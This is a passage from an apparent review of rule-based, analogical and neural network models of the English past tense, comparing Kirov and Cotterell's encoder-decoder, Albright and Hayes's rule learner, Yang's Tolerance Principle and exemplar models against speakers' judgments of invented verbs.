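Pinker and Prince had argued that separate networks for each inflection would each have to learn the same sound patterns. Kirov and Cotterell's joint network learned the past tense, the past participle, the *-ing* form and the third-person singular with the same weights. An extra symbol in the input indicated which form to produce, so *take* gave *took* with the past tense symbol and *taken* with the participle symbol.

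The joint network and the past-tense network did not differ significantly in final accuracy, but the joint network reached this level in fewer passes through the data. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that shared sound patterns made each inflection easier to learn.

Two other features of the experiment could explain at least some of the gain. Each training pass for the joint network contained about four times as many word pairs, so its weights were adjusted more often. Most English verbs also have the same past tense and past participle, so the joint network practised *walked* twice in every pass. Only the third-person singular has a different ending whose voicing varies in the same way, as in *kicks* and *hugs*. A stricter test would withhold the past tenses and participles of all verbs ending in *k* but keep forms such as *kicks*, then check whether the joint network chose /t/ for *kicked*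 more reliably than the past-tense network.

### Pinker and Prince's objections after 2018

Kirov and Cotterell claimed to have answered many of Pinker and Prince's objections. The table includes some objections that their experiment did not address.

| Objection to the 1986 network | Position after the 2018 experiment |
|---|---|
| It gives some different words the same code, such as *algal* and *algalgal*. | Answered: the encoder preserves the order and number of sounds. |
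| It treats *slit* and *silt* as having nothing in common. | Answered: the two words share all four embeddings. |
| It gets many new regular verbs wrong and gives no answer for some. | Answered: 98.9% were correct, and the decoder always has a most probable form. |
| It cannot share sound patterns across inflections. | Partly answered by joint training. |
| It cannot learn to copy any stem, whatever its sounds. | Not tested. |
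| It does not explain why regular and irregular verbs behave differently. | Not answered. |
| It cannot distinguish words that sound alike. | Left open. |
| It can learn patterns that no language has. | Left open. |
| It has no rules, and people do. | Set aside. |

The objection about copying also applies to ordinary verbs. Pinker and Prince argued that the 1986 network made it an accident that *walked* contains *walk*, because it replaced every feature of the stem. An encoder-decoder also has to rewrite the stem symbol by symbol, so it can change a vowel that should stay the same. Ma and Gao therefore gave some of their transformers a mechanism that can copy a symbol directly from the input. In 16 comparisons, it improved accuracy on new regular verbs in ten and reduced it in four. The mechanism can copy any symbol, so it supplies a limited version of the variable that Pinker and Prince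 said was missing. But the researchers built it in, so its success does not show that a network would develop such a variable by itself.

Kirov and Cotterell's network also has no phonetic features. They considered this an advantage, since the network learned when to use /t/, /d/ and /ɪd/ without labels for which sounds are voiced. But this design doesn't account for Halle's *Bach* example. The final consonant would be a new symbol with an untrained embedding, so the network would have no basis for treating it as voiceless.

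Verbs that sound alike, such as *write/wrote* and *right/righted*, remain a problem for any network that receives only sounds. Kirov and Cotterell replied that the rule learner Pinker and Prince proposed could not distinguish them either, and that a marker in the input could separate them. This would work for known pairs, but for a new verb such as *fly out*, the marker would have to indicate that the verb comes from a noun, and the network would still need a way to detect that. Pinker and Prince had anticipated such repairs and argued that connectionists could fix some of the network's faults only by borrowing from the symbolic theory.

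Their objection about impossible languages concerns what the network could learn if trained differently, for example to reverse every word. Kirov and Cotterell accepted that an encoder-decoder could probably learn patterns that no language has, but suggested, without testing it, that some might take longer to learn than others. They added that every sufficiently complex learner has such biases, including those that use rules, so the objection does not apply only to networks.

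The difference between regular and irregular verbs is harder to dismiss. Pinker and Prince complained that the 1986 network treated regular verbs as another family that happened to be very large. The 2018 experiment cannot rule this out for its own network, because 96% of its verbs were regular. When Ma and Gao trained the basic transformer on their full set of verb types, it got 97% of new regular verbs right. This fell to 73% when each training pass contained 129 regular and 129 irregular verbs, and to 59% with only 48 regular verbs per pass. Ma and Gao took the effect of type frequency as a sign of partly symbolic learning, but it fits Pinker and Prince's complaint at least as well, since a default rule should not depend on regular verbs being the majority. The networks with fewer regular verbs also received fewer examples in total, which may account for part of the drop.

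### Rules and separate paths

Kirov and Cotterell set aside the question of whether the network has rules, which was the central issue for Pinker and Prince. Replying to questions from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince denied ever having claimed that such networks could not in principle learn the past tense. They wanted to know which theory of human psychology was true, a question that high accuracy does not settle.

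They distinguished three ways networks might relate to symbolic rules. Under "implementational connectionism", networks carry out symbolic rules. Under "eliminative connectionism", which they attributed to Rumelhart and McClelland, networks replace rules, which at best approximately describe what the network does. Under "revisionist-symbol-processing connectionism", which lies between these two, the mind works with symbols, but the way networks compute leads theorists to propose very different symbols and operations. The encoder-decoder's results are compatible with all three.

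Prince and Pinker (1988) added in a September message that connectionists could not both defend a particular kind of network that makes testable predictions and appeal to networks so general that they explain nothing without the rules they happen to carry out. This argument applies more strongly to the encoder-decoder than to the 1986 network, because the encoder-decoder can learn a much wider range of patterns. But a trained encoder-decoder does make testable predictions, since it assigns a probability to every possible past tense of a nonce verb.

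Kirov and Cotterell said that the network's internal computations were opaque, so they could not tell whether it contained two separable paths. Training could have given some units a larger role in regular verbs and others a larger role in irregular ones. Researchers could test this by disabling groups of units and checking whether the damage impairs one kind of verb but spares the other, as the dual-route account predicts for some patients with brain damage.

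## Graded rules and analogy

Several accounts fall between the dual-route account, which has one rule for regular verbs, and the single-route account, which has none. All of them can be worked through by hand. Albright and Hayes's minimal generalization learner builds thousands of rules and scores each one. The linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle sets how many exceptions a rule can have before learners stop extending it to new words. Exemplar models have no rules and compare a new verb with the verbs in memory. The accounts differ most on regular forms, particularly on whether *blafed* can be a better past tense than *guded* when both just add the regular ending.

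### Merging two verbs into a rule

Albright and Hayes (2002), in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, describe a program that learns rules from pairs of present and past forms, written phonetically. For each pair, it finds the longest stretch that the two forms share from the left, then the longest stretch that the remainders share from the right. It treats whatever is left as the change. *Miss/missed* gives the rule "add /t/ after mɪs at the end of the word", which covers only that verb, and *press/pressed* gives a similar rule.

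Both rules make the same change, so the program compares their contexts, working outwards from the ending.

| Position | miss | press | Merged rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| last sound | s | s | s |
| sound before it | ɪ | ɛ | any vowel with the features that ɪ and ɛ share |
| everything earlier | m | pr | anything |

The merged rule would also cover an invented verb such as *wiss*. It keeps as much shared material as possible, hence the name "minimal generalization". The program then merges it with further verbs. *Laugh* ends in f, so the next rule keeps only what f and s have in common and adds /t/ after any voiceless fricative, the hissing sounds that end *laugh*, *bath*, *miss* and *wash*. Merging with *jump* widens the context to other voiceless consonants. The program keeps the narrow rules alongside the broad ones. Wilson and Li (2021), in *Were We There Already?*, reimplemented this part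 of the program and obtained 30,728 rules from 5,803 English verbs, but only 263 of the rules could affect its predictions.

A rule learned from *hug* and *rub* adds /d/ after voiced stops, but it turns *need* into *needd*. Albright and Hayes give the program a list of sound sequences that cannot end an English word, including dd. When the program finds that an extra vowel repairs the word, it counts *needed* as a success for the /d/ rule. It learns the change from /d/ to /t/ in a similar way. With these repairs, its broadest rule adds /d/ to any verb, which is the rule Pinker and Prince proposed. The program can also inflect Halle's example *Bach*, because the foreign consonant shares features with f and k.

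The learner therefore has a rule-like component in the strict sense. It also has many narrower rules for the same ending, which the dual-route account does not include.

### Scoring the rules

A rule's scope is the number of known verbs that fit its context, and its hits are the verbs it inflects correctly. Reliability is hits divided by scope. But a rule that is right five times out of five is less trustworthy than one that is right 990 times out of 1,000, so Albright and Hayes discount small samples. For a rule with x hits and a scope of n,

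p* = (x + 0.5) / (n + 1)

confidence = p* − z√(p*(1 − p*) / n).

z depends on a setting, α, which controls how severe the discount is. Wilson and Li follow Albright and Hayes in setting α to 0.55. They give a confidence of 0.90 for a rule with five hits out of five, which fits a z of about 0.126. For that rule, p* is 5.5/6, or 0.917, and the square root is 0.124, so the confidence is 0.917 − 0.126 × 0.124 = 0.901. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

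| Hits and scope | Reliability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 300 of 360 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 990 of 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Wilson and Li considered this a modest penalty and also tried a harsher score, hits/(scope + 10), which gives the five-verb rule only 0.33. The original formula matched people's ratings better in German and English, and the harsher one did better in Dutch.

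To inflect a new verb, the program finds the highest-scoring rule that applies for each possible change and gives the resulting form that rule's score. Other rules don't affect that form's score, whether they produce the same form or a different one.

This can create sharp boundaries between similar verbs. When Wilson and Li applied a version of the program to invented verbs, *lung* as the past of *ling* scored 0.67 and *shung* as the past of *shing* scored 0.61. *Fung* was impossible as the past of *fing*, because no verb with that vowel change has a sound like f before the vowel. Wilson and Li proposed testing speakers on such pairs. If people find *fung* nearly as good as *shung*, the program's rules are too narrow.

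Merging can also produce rules that are too broad. In an example from Albright and Hayes, the program has been trained on 600 verbs, and a rule adding /t/ after stops and fricatives gives the correct past tense for 300 of the 360 verbs it applies to. A phonological rule changes the ending to /d/ where necessary. The program then processes *burn/burnt* and creates a rule that adds /t/ after any consonant. This rule is correct for 301 of 511 verbs, a reliability of 0.59, so *prant* becomes a fairly good past tense for the invented verb *pran*, even though the rule is correct for only one of the 151 verbs added by the wider context.

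Albright and Hayes designed a check, called impugnment, that lowers a broad rule's score when a narrower rule accounts for most of its correct predictions. In this example, the score would fall to about 0.01. But their participants gave forms like *prant* surprisingly high ratings, and the program matched people best with the check switched off. Albright and Hayes suspected that Americans associate *burnt* with literary English and therefore rate such forms generously. They had no independent evidence for this, so the experiment did not support a check they had thought essential.

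### Islands of reliability

An island of reliability is a context in which one change works especially consistently. All English verbs that end in a voiceless fricative are regular, so *blafe* is in an island for the regular ending. Irregular changes have islands too. The change from ɪ to ʌ has one before ŋ, as in *cling* and *fling*.

Albright and Hayes used their program to choose 41 nonce verbs, all ordinary-sounding and one syllable long.

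| Island for the regular ending | Island for an irregular change | Number of verbs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 10 | blafe, tesh, wiss |
| no | yes | 11 | gleed, scride, spling |
| yes | yes | 10 | bize, rife, stip |
| no | no | 10 | gude, nung, shilk |

Participants produced past tenses for these verbs and rated proposed forms from 1 to 7. The next table gives the linear correlations between the program's scores and the participants' answers.

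| Past tense form | Ratings | Share of people who produced the form |
|---|---|---|
| regular | 0.745 | 0.695 |
| irregular | 0.570 | 0.333 |

The correlations for regular forms are the important ones, because a single rule for every regular past tense would give people no reason to prefer the ending on *blafe* to the same ending on *gude*. People nevertheless gave higher ratings to regular forms on islands for the regular ending. Albright and Hayes found that competition between regular and irregular forms affected the ratings of both, so *splinged* may sound worse because *splung* sounds good. This competition could not explain all of the variation among regular forms, as a supporter of the dual-route account might propose.

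Wilson and Li's work suggests another explanation for part of the gap between the groups. In a different set of English ratings, they suspected that people disliked regular past tenses of verbs ending in t or d, because a form like *vinded* can sound as if it has two past tense endings. None of Albright and Hayes's 20 verbs on islands for the regular ending ends in t or d, but seven of the other 21 do, including *drit* and *gude*. A dislike of apparently doubled endings could therefore widen the gap even if speakers had only one regular rule.

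The choice of verbs also favours the program. Albright and Hayes selected them to produce a wide range of scores, and a random set would probably give lower correlations. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a rule whose output is equally good for every stem.

They are easier to reconcile with Prasada and Pinker's finding that people readily accept the regular ending on odd-sounding verbs. A verb can be unlike any known verb as a whole and still end in a sound that very reliably takes the regular ending. *Ploamph*, for example, resembles few English words, but it ends in an f sound, so it lies on the same island as *blafe*.

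### Two scores on real irregular verbs

In Kirov and Cotterell's results, the rule learner got none of the irregular test verbs right. Wiemerslage and colleagues report that the same learner got 38.0% of irregular verbs and 99.7% of regular verbs right. They used Albright and Hayes's full list of 4,253 verbs, 218 of them irregular, whereas Kirov and Cotterell's list lacked 50 of the irregular verbs. The two teams also divided their verbs differently.

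Luck in how the verbs were divided is unlikely to explain the difference. Each test set had only about 22 irregular verbs, so 38% is about eight. But a program with a 38% chance of getting each verb right would miss all 22 only about once in 37,000 attempts. Kirov and Cotterell's version also gave the regular ending to every irregular verb in its training data. The extra irregular verbs may have strengthened some irregular rules, or the teams may have run or scored the program differently. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

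Albright and Hayes's own test does not settle the matter either. They divided their list of verbs into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. The program's first choice was regular for "virtually every verb". This suggests that it got close to 0% of the irregular verbs right, but 38% of the irregular verbs is only 2% of the whole list, so the phrase is consistent with either figure. Albright and Hayes think people produce irregular past tenses of real verbs only from memory, so, like Kirov and Cotterell, they did not count a preference for regular forms against a model.

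### The Tolerance Principle

The minimal generalization learner gives every rule a degree of confidence. Yang's account instead divides rules into productive and unproductive ones. Yang (2005), in *On productivity*, introduced the Tolerance Principle as a procedure for making that decision. A rule that could apply to N words is productive only if its number of exceptions, e, satisfies

e ≤ N / ln N,

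where ln is the natural logarithm. With more exceptions than this, learners memorize the words one by one.

Albright and Hayes's list has 4,253 verbs, so the limit on exceptions is 4,253/ln 4,253, or about 509. Only 218 of the verbs are irregular, so the *-ed* rule passes easily. However, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, Yang warns against counting every available word, because children learn the rules of their language from much smaller vocabularies. In five million words of speech to children, he found 1,022 verbs in the past tense, 127 of them irregular. The limit for that vocabulary is 147, so *-ed* passes by only 20 verbs.

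A child who knows fewer verbs might not have a productive past tense rule. With 100 verbs, the limit is 21 exceptions, so a child who knew 70 regular and 30 irregular verbs would not have one. Since many of the most frequent English verbs are irregular, this could explain why children use *went* correctly for a time and only later begin to say *goed*.

The formula compares two ways of finding a past tense. Without a productive rule, the speaker searches a list ordered by frequency, and the word in tenth place takes ten steps to reach. With a rule, the speaker checks the exceptions first, so every regular verb takes e steps. Yang assumes Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The average search times are then

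without a rule: N / H(N)

with a rule: (e/N) × e/H(e) + (1 − e/N) × e,

where H(N) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For 100 words, a search without a rule takes 19.3 steps on average. With a rule and 10 exceptions, it takes 9.3 steps, so the rule saves time. With 30 exceptions, it takes 23.3 steps, and the full list is faster. Yang obtains N/ln N by using ln N as an approximation to H(N).

Experiments with children support the threshold. Yang describes one in which he, Kathryn Schuler and Elissa Newport taught children nine invented nouns. The formula allows just over four exceptions among nine words. When five nouns shared a plural ending and four were exceptions, almost all the children extended the ending to new nouns. When only three shared it and six were exceptions, none did. For 16 items, the limit is 5.8 exceptions. In another experiment, 14-month-old infants generalized a word-order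 pattern that had 5 exceptions among 16 items, but not one that had 6.

These experiments support the threshold but not the search process from which Yang derived it. The formula is a poor approximation for small numbers, and the exact calculation for nine words allows only three exceptions, so the children with four exceptions should not have generalized. The infants encountered all the items equally often, whereas the derivation assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Yang acknowledges both problems and calls the principle "unreasonably, and puzzlingly, effective".

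Chodorow and Valian tested the original Tolerance Principle on records of eight children's speech, and the data from seven of them contradicted it. In *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, Yang (2023) answered a different objection, that frequency alone cannot determine productivity, by saying that the principle had always described how frequency interacts with other parts of the grammar. The researcher must first decide which words a rule could apply to, and this choice affects both the number of those words (N) and the number of exceptions (e).

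The principle's prediction also differs from the behavior of the networks in Ma and Gao's experiment. With 129 regular and 129 irregular verbs, the principle allows at most 46 exceptions, so a learner should not extend *-ed* to new verbs at all. Their transformer still inflected most new regular verbs correctly. It behaved as if the productivity of *-ed* had declined gradually instead of disappearing suddenly.

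On Yang's account, a rule is either productive or not, so adults' irregular answers in wug tests need a separate explanation. He attributes them to the task, noting that the children Berko tested hardly ever gave such answers and that English verbs have almost never become irregular in this way. But Wilson and Li note that the *fling/flung* pattern has gained new verbs over the history of English. Yang's explanation would also have to account for why people's ratings of regular forms vary with the sound of the stem.

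### Inflecting by similarity

An exemplar model inflects a new word by its summed similarity to stored words of each class. The best-known version is the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed to explain how people sort objects into categories. In this model, the similarity between a new item i and a stored item j is

s(i, j) = e^(−c × d(i, j)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…, d is the distance between the items, and c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The probability of a class is its members' total similarity to the new item, divided by the total for all classes.

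Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological convergence as on-line lexical analogy*, applied the model to invented verbs such as *splive*. In a small example of how it works, a speaker knows only *strive*, *drive* and *hive*. Each missing or dissimilar sound adds 1 to the distance, each pair of similar sounds adds 0.5, and c is 1.

| Stored verb | Past tense | Distance from splive | Similarity |
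|---|---|---|---|
| strive | strove | 1 | 0.368 |
| drive | drove | 2 | 0.135 |
| hive | hived | 3 | 0.050 |

The two irregular verbs have a total similarity of 0.503, and the regular verb has 0.050. The probability of *splove* is therefore 0.503/0.553, or 0.91. If the speaker knew ten more regular verbs as distant as *hive*, the regular total would rise to 0.548 and the probability of *splove* would fall to 0.48. Many weak resemblances can outweigh a few strong ones. The minimal generalization learner, by contrast, uses only the best rule for each form.

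With a realistic vocabulary, Rácz and colleagues' exemplar model gave *splived* a score of 0.57, and their version of the rule learner gave it 0.73. People chose *splived* over *splove* 42% of the time. Across 256 invented verbs, the two models predicted people's choices about equally well, with agreement scores of 0.58 for the exemplar model and 0.59 for the rule learner, where 0.5 is chance. Neither predicts individual choices well, partly because some people prefer irregular forms much more than others do. But each model explained some variation that the other did not, so Rácz and colleagues concluded that speakers use both rules and analogy.

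Rácz and colleagues then had people play a word-matching game with an automated partner that used more or fewer regular forms than they did. Afterwards, people's overall rate of regular forms moved towards the partner's, and the pattern of change depended on which verbs the partner had made regular. Strengthening or weakening a single default rule should have changed all verbs alike. When the researchers added the verbs from the game to each model's vocabulary, only the exemplar model reproduced the change in people's preferences. Such quick adjustments may depend on recent examples even if people's long-standing preferences also involve rules.

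Albright and Hayes had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2003. Their own exemplar model failed to find patterns that depend on an abstract property, such as ending in any voiceless fricative, and sometimes favoured an implausible form because of one very similar verb. The model is also limited to choosing between classes, so another mechanism has to build *splove* after it chooses the irregular class.

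These faults may not apply to all analogical models. *The English past tense* reports that a different one, developed by the linguist Royal Skousen, performs as well as the minimal generalization learner. Albright and Hayes had tried Skousen's model in 2002 and found no settings that matched their data well. Conclusions about analogy can therefore depend on the choice of model and settings.

### What each account predicts

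In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson distinguish the two poles by whether the regular ending applies uniformly, regardless of how the verb sounds. Three invented verbs illustrate the difference. *Spling* resembles irregular verbs, *blafe* resembles verbs that reliably take the regular ending, and *smairg*, one of Prasada and Pinker's odd-sounding verbs, resembles very few verbs. *Ploamph*, another of their odd-sounding verbs, would be a poor choice for the last case because the rule learner rates the regular ending as highly reliable after its final f sound.

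*Spling* does little to distinguish the accounts, since all but Yang's explain *splung* by its resemblance to known verbs. Comparing *blafed* with *smairged* is more useful, provided that researchers account for the oddness of *smairg* itself. A difference between them would be evidence against a uniform rule, but it would not show whether speakers use graded rules, stored examples or a network.

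| Account | spling | blafe | smairg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-route | *splung* by analogy, or *splinged* by rule | *blafed*, by the same rule as any regular form | *smairged*, as good as *blafed* relative to its stem |
| Minimal generalization learner | *splung* scores well; *splinged* is possible | *blafed*, with very high confidence | *smairged*, from a broader rule with lower confidence |
| Tolerance Principle | *splinged*; *splung* is an effect of the task | *blafed*, because *-ed* is productive | *smairged*, for the same reason |
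| Exemplar model | *splung*, with strong support from *cling* and *fling* | *blafed*, with support from many similar regular verbs | probably *smairged*, because most verbs are regular, but with weak support |
| Single-route network | *splung* and *splinged* compete | *blafed*, with high probability | usually *smairged*, but less reliably than *blafed* |

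## Invented English verbs, models compared with speakers

Albright and Hayes's invented verbs have become the standard English wug test for neural networks. The full set from 2003 has 58 verbs. Of these, 41 test islands of reliability, and the rest include verbs modelled on pairs like *burn/burnt* and others that might remind speakers of one particular real verb. Each verb has one regular past-tense candidate and one or two irregular ones, for a total of 58 regular and 74 irregular candidates. For *rife*, the candidates are *rifed*, *rofe* and *riff*. Researchers disagree about whether networks predict speakers' answers better than Albright and Hayes's own rule learner does.

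### The first comparison

Kirov and Cotterell compared their encoder-decoder's probabilities with the answers of 24 participants, who had produced past tenses without seeing any candidates. They trained a new network for this test because Albright and Hayes had transcribed the sounds differently. The network's rank correlation with the speakers was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. The rule learner's correlations were 0.35 and 0.36. Kirov and Cotterell described the network's performance as "substantially human-like".

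The network's lead is small for a test with so few verbs. If the 58 verbs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the network's correlation of 0.48 would run from about 0.25 to 0.66, which includes the rule learner's 0.35. Both models inflected the same verbs, so the difference is less uncertain than this interval suggests, but Kirov and Cotterell reported no significance test for it. Their figures also came from a single trained network.

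### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A network starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. Networks with the same design and training data but different seeds end up with different weights. Corkery and colleagues trained 20 copies of Kirov and Cotterell's network with different seeds, ten on the original verb list and ten on Albright and Hayes's longer one. On average, the networks got more than 99% of the verbs in their training data right.

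On the invented verbs, the 20 networks' rank correlations with speakers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular forms. Kirov and Cotterell's correlation of 0.48 for regular forms is towards the top of the range, and their 0.45 for irregular forms is above all 20 networks. Corkery and colleagues concluded that Kirov and Cotterell's figures were probably unrepresentative.

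They also suspected that the rank correlation exaggerated the instability, because most networks gave more than 98% of the probability to a single form. The table shows one network's most probable past tenses for two of the verbs.

| Rank | Past tense of *nold* | Probability | Past tense of *murn* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nolded | 0.9869 | murned | 0.8636 |
| 2 | nelt | 0.0120 | murnt | 0.1363 |
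| 3 | neelded | 0.0004 | another form | below 0.0001 |

This confidence comes from training. Almost every verb in the training data has only one correct past tense, and training reduces −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives that form. Because −ln p keeps falling as p rises (0.105 at 0.90, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999), training keeps taking probability away from every alternative, including plausible ones. The network then gives similarly lopsided probabilities for invented verbs, even though speakers often disagree about their past tenses.

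Corkery and colleagues acknowledged that training on speakers' range of answers would produce a better match. They rejected this as a model of learning because people hear individual past tenses, not the percentage of speakers who would use each form.

Rank correlations are unreliable when probabilities are lopsided, because tiny differences can change the ranks. When dozens of regular forms all have probabilities close to 1, their order may be largely noise.

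Corkery and colleagues therefore tried a measure that compares only forms of the same verb. A network succeeds on a verb if the network's five most probable forms include all of Albright and Hayes's candidates for that verb. The network in the table succeeds on *murn* but fails on *nold*, because the unchanged past tense *nold* is not in its top five. The networks succeeded on 39% to 47% of the verbs when trained on the longer list, and on 29% to 44% when trained on the original one.

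Corkery and colleagues considered these results unstable too. For the longer list, though, the scores varied by only about five verbs, and the low scores are arguably a bigger problem than the variation, since even the best network omitted a plausible candidate for more than half the verbs.

The networks usually agreed on the most probable form of each verb but rarely on the second most probable. Across the ten networks trained on the longer list, 281 different forms ranked second, or nearly five per verb. So the seed mainly affects the less probable forms, which include most of the irregular candidates.

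### Fifty networks as fifty speakers

A production probability combines answers from many people, so a single network may be the wrong comparison. Corkery and colleagues trained 50 networks and treated each as one participant. They sampled 100 past tenses per verb from each network according to its probabilities, then pooled the 5,000 answers for each verb.

The pooled answers had a rank correlation with speakers of 0.45 for regular forms and 0.19 for irregular forms. For single networks, the paper reports average correlations of 0.28 (regular) and 0.22 (irregular) in the text, but 0.32 and 0.31 in a table. By either set of averages, pooling improved the match for regular forms and worsened it for irregular ones.

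Pooling removed most of the implausible forms. Each network produced different odd forms, so no single odd form made up many of the 5,000 answers. Nearly all the pooled answers were candidates that Albright and Hayes had listed, and people gave more unlisted forms than the networks did. The networks also followed the broad pattern in the human data, producing more irregular forms for verbs that resemble many real irregular verbs.

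The differences were clearer for individual verbs. Speakers preferred an irregular form for only one verb, *chind*, which they tended to leave unchanged. The pooled networks preferred an irregular form for four verbs, including *chound* for *chind*.

Corkery and colleagues also examined one network's internal encoder representations, which grouped verbs by their final sounds. *Spling* was near irregular verbs, and the network produced *splung*. The network also produced *stup* for *stip*, although *stip* was among regular verbs that rhyme with *trip* and *clip*. Similarity to known verbs, at least as measured in these representations, does not fully explain when the network produced an irregular form.

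Treating seeds as speakers has another weakness, which training more networks would not fix. All 50 networks learned from the same verbs, whereas people differ in vocabulary and dialect, and Rácz and colleagues found that some people prefer irregular forms much more than others do. Different random weights may not reproduce this variation.

### Better predictions after less training

Long training might make the networks too confident, so Corkery and colleagues tested whether stopping earlier would improve the fit to speakers. They measured the fit after every ten passes through the training data. The correlations were highest after the first ten passes, at 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones. The most probable form had an average probability of 0.92 at that point, compared with 0.97 after 100 passes.

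However, the networks best predicted adults' answers to invented verbs after ten passes through the training data, and at that point they got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right, even though all of these verbs were in the data. An adult who accepts *splung* also knows *went*, so the networks were still poor models of adults. Corkery and colleagues called this a "fundamental tension" between the two tasks.

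A separate memory for real irregular verbs could remove the tension, since the partly trained network would then only have to inflect new verbs. But this would mean abandoning the claim that a single mechanism inflects all verbs, and the system would resemble a dual-route model with a network in place of the rule.

Corkery and colleagues also tried giving the networks more exposure to common irregular verbs by repeating each verb in proportion to its token frequency, but the networks then matched speakers less well. Using the logarithm of the frequency, which narrows the gap between common and rare verbs, had no effect.

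### How the choice of measure affects the result

Kirov and Cotterell compared models only with production probabilities, and only by rank. Corkery and colleagues also used acceptability ratings and linear correlations. The table shows their results for the rule learner, for single networks (averaged over ten) and for the 50 pooled networks.

| Human data | Correlation | Forms | Rule learner | Single network | Pooled networks |
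|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| production | rank | regular | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| production | rank | irregular | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| production | linear | regular | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| production | linear | irregular | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| rating | rank | regular | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| rating | rank | irregular | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| rating | linear | regular | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| rating | linear | irregular | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

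The rule learner has the highest correlation in six of the eight rows. It loses one of the other two by a margin too small to matter (0.14 against 0.17). It loses the other on regular forms, with production probabilities and rank correlation. Kirov and Cotterell used this combination, and it is the one on which the rule learner does worst for regular forms.

The single networks matched ratings at least as well as they matched production data, though there are reasons to expect production data to favour networks and ratings to favour the rule learner. A network's probabilities for all the possible past tenses of a verb add up to 1, as production probabilities do, so one form's probability can rise only if others fall. The rule learner scores each form separately, much as a person can give high ratings to both *splinged* and *splung*.

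One explanation is that ratings contain more information about unpopular forms. If 2% of speakers would produce a form, there is a 62% chance that none of 24 participants will do so. Its measured production probability will then be zero, the same as for a form nobody would say, whereas ratings can distinguish the two. Production data are the more direct test of what people say, but 24 participants are too few to rank rare irregular forms reliably.

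The choice between rank and linear correlation matters most for the rule learner's predictions of regular production, where the rank correlation is 0.35 and the linear correlation is 0.62. Linear correlation gives more weight to verbs with extreme values, so the rule learner may identify the few verbs for which speakers often avoid the regular form without ordering the rest correctly. Neither measure is clearly better, so a higher score on only one is weak evidence that a model is more humanlike.

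The choice of verbs also affects the comparison. The rule learner's linear correlation with people's irregular productions was 0.33 on the 41 verbs chosen for islands of reliability, but only 0.14 on the full set.

### Transformers and simpler networks

Wiemerslage and colleagues compared a transformer with four recurrent encoder-decoders. Two of the four read the word in both directions, as Kirov and Cotterell's network does, and two read it only from beginning to end. In each pair, one network had attention and the other did not.

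Wiemerslage and colleagues trained ten copies of each network on 80% of Albright and Hayes's verbs and averaged the copies' probabilities for each form before calculating correlations. A form's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities, so longer forms tend to get lower values. If each symbol has a probability of 0.9, a form with four symbols has a probability of 0.66 and a form with seven has 0.48. To correct for this, they took the nth root of each form's probability, where n is its number of symbols, which gives 0.9 for both forms. The next table shows accuracy on real verbs outside the training data, followed by rank correlations with people's answers to the invented verbs.

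| Model | Real regular verbs correct (%) | Real irregular verbs correct (%) | Production, regular | Production, irregular | Rating, regular | Rating, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.2 | 11.0 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Both directions, attention | 97.5 | 9.1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Both directions, no attention | 82.7 | 7.6 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| One direction, attention | 96.5 | 20.0 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
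| One direction, no attention | 77.7 | 10.5 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Rule learner | 99.7 | 38.0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The transformer has the highest correlation in all four columns and is the first network to beat the rule learner on ratings of both regular and irregular forms. But the rule learner did better in Corkery and colleagues' study, where it learned from all of Albright and Hayes's verbs and reached 0.55 for regular forms and 0.57 for irregular ones. The transformer's lead over those figures is only 0.03 and 0.01. The transformer was trained without a fifth of the verbs and might also have improved with them, so the two models are best regarded as roughly equal.

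Ma and Gao reached a less favourable conclusion about transformers. They tried 56 combinations of training data, copying mechanism and extra labels that required the network to output a verb's class before inflecting it. For regular forms, the linear correlation with people's production averaged 0.31 (range −0.19 to 0.70), and the rank correlation with people's ratings averaged 0.48 (range 0.02 to 0.79). For irregular forms, the averages were 0.32 for production and 0.31 for ratings.

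Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how they measured the transformers' preferences. Wiemerslage and colleagues used the models' probabilities directly. Ma and Gao took five answers per verb from each of five seeds, so a form's share of the 25 answers could change only in steps of four percentage points, which could hide small differences in probability. One of their best models produced no irregular forms for 27 of the 58 verbs, and another produced none for 36.

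Ma and Gao saw this as a real difference from people, who gave at least some irregular answers for every verb except *nace*. When a verb had two irregular candidates, people usually produced both, whereas the models tended to produce only one. The models' answers varied too little, even where their most likely answer matched people's.

In Ma and Gao's study, the model that best matched speakers was less accurate on real regular verbs, a trade-off similar to the one Corkery and colleagues found. This model was a basic transformer that saw equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs in each training pass. Its correlations with production and ratings were 0.62 and 0.74 for regular forms and 0.44 and 0.45 for irregular forms, but it got only 73% of new real regular verbs right. A transformer that learned verbs in proportion to their use, and named each verb's class first, got 98% right. Its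 correlations were 0.57 and 0.59 for regular forms but only 0.22 on both measures for irregular forms.

These highest correlations also overstate how well the models would predict answers for other verbs. With 56 settings and 58 verbs, some settings will match people's answers partly by luck. Choosing the setting with one group of invented verbs and scoring it on another would be a fairer test.

### Accuracy and human likeness

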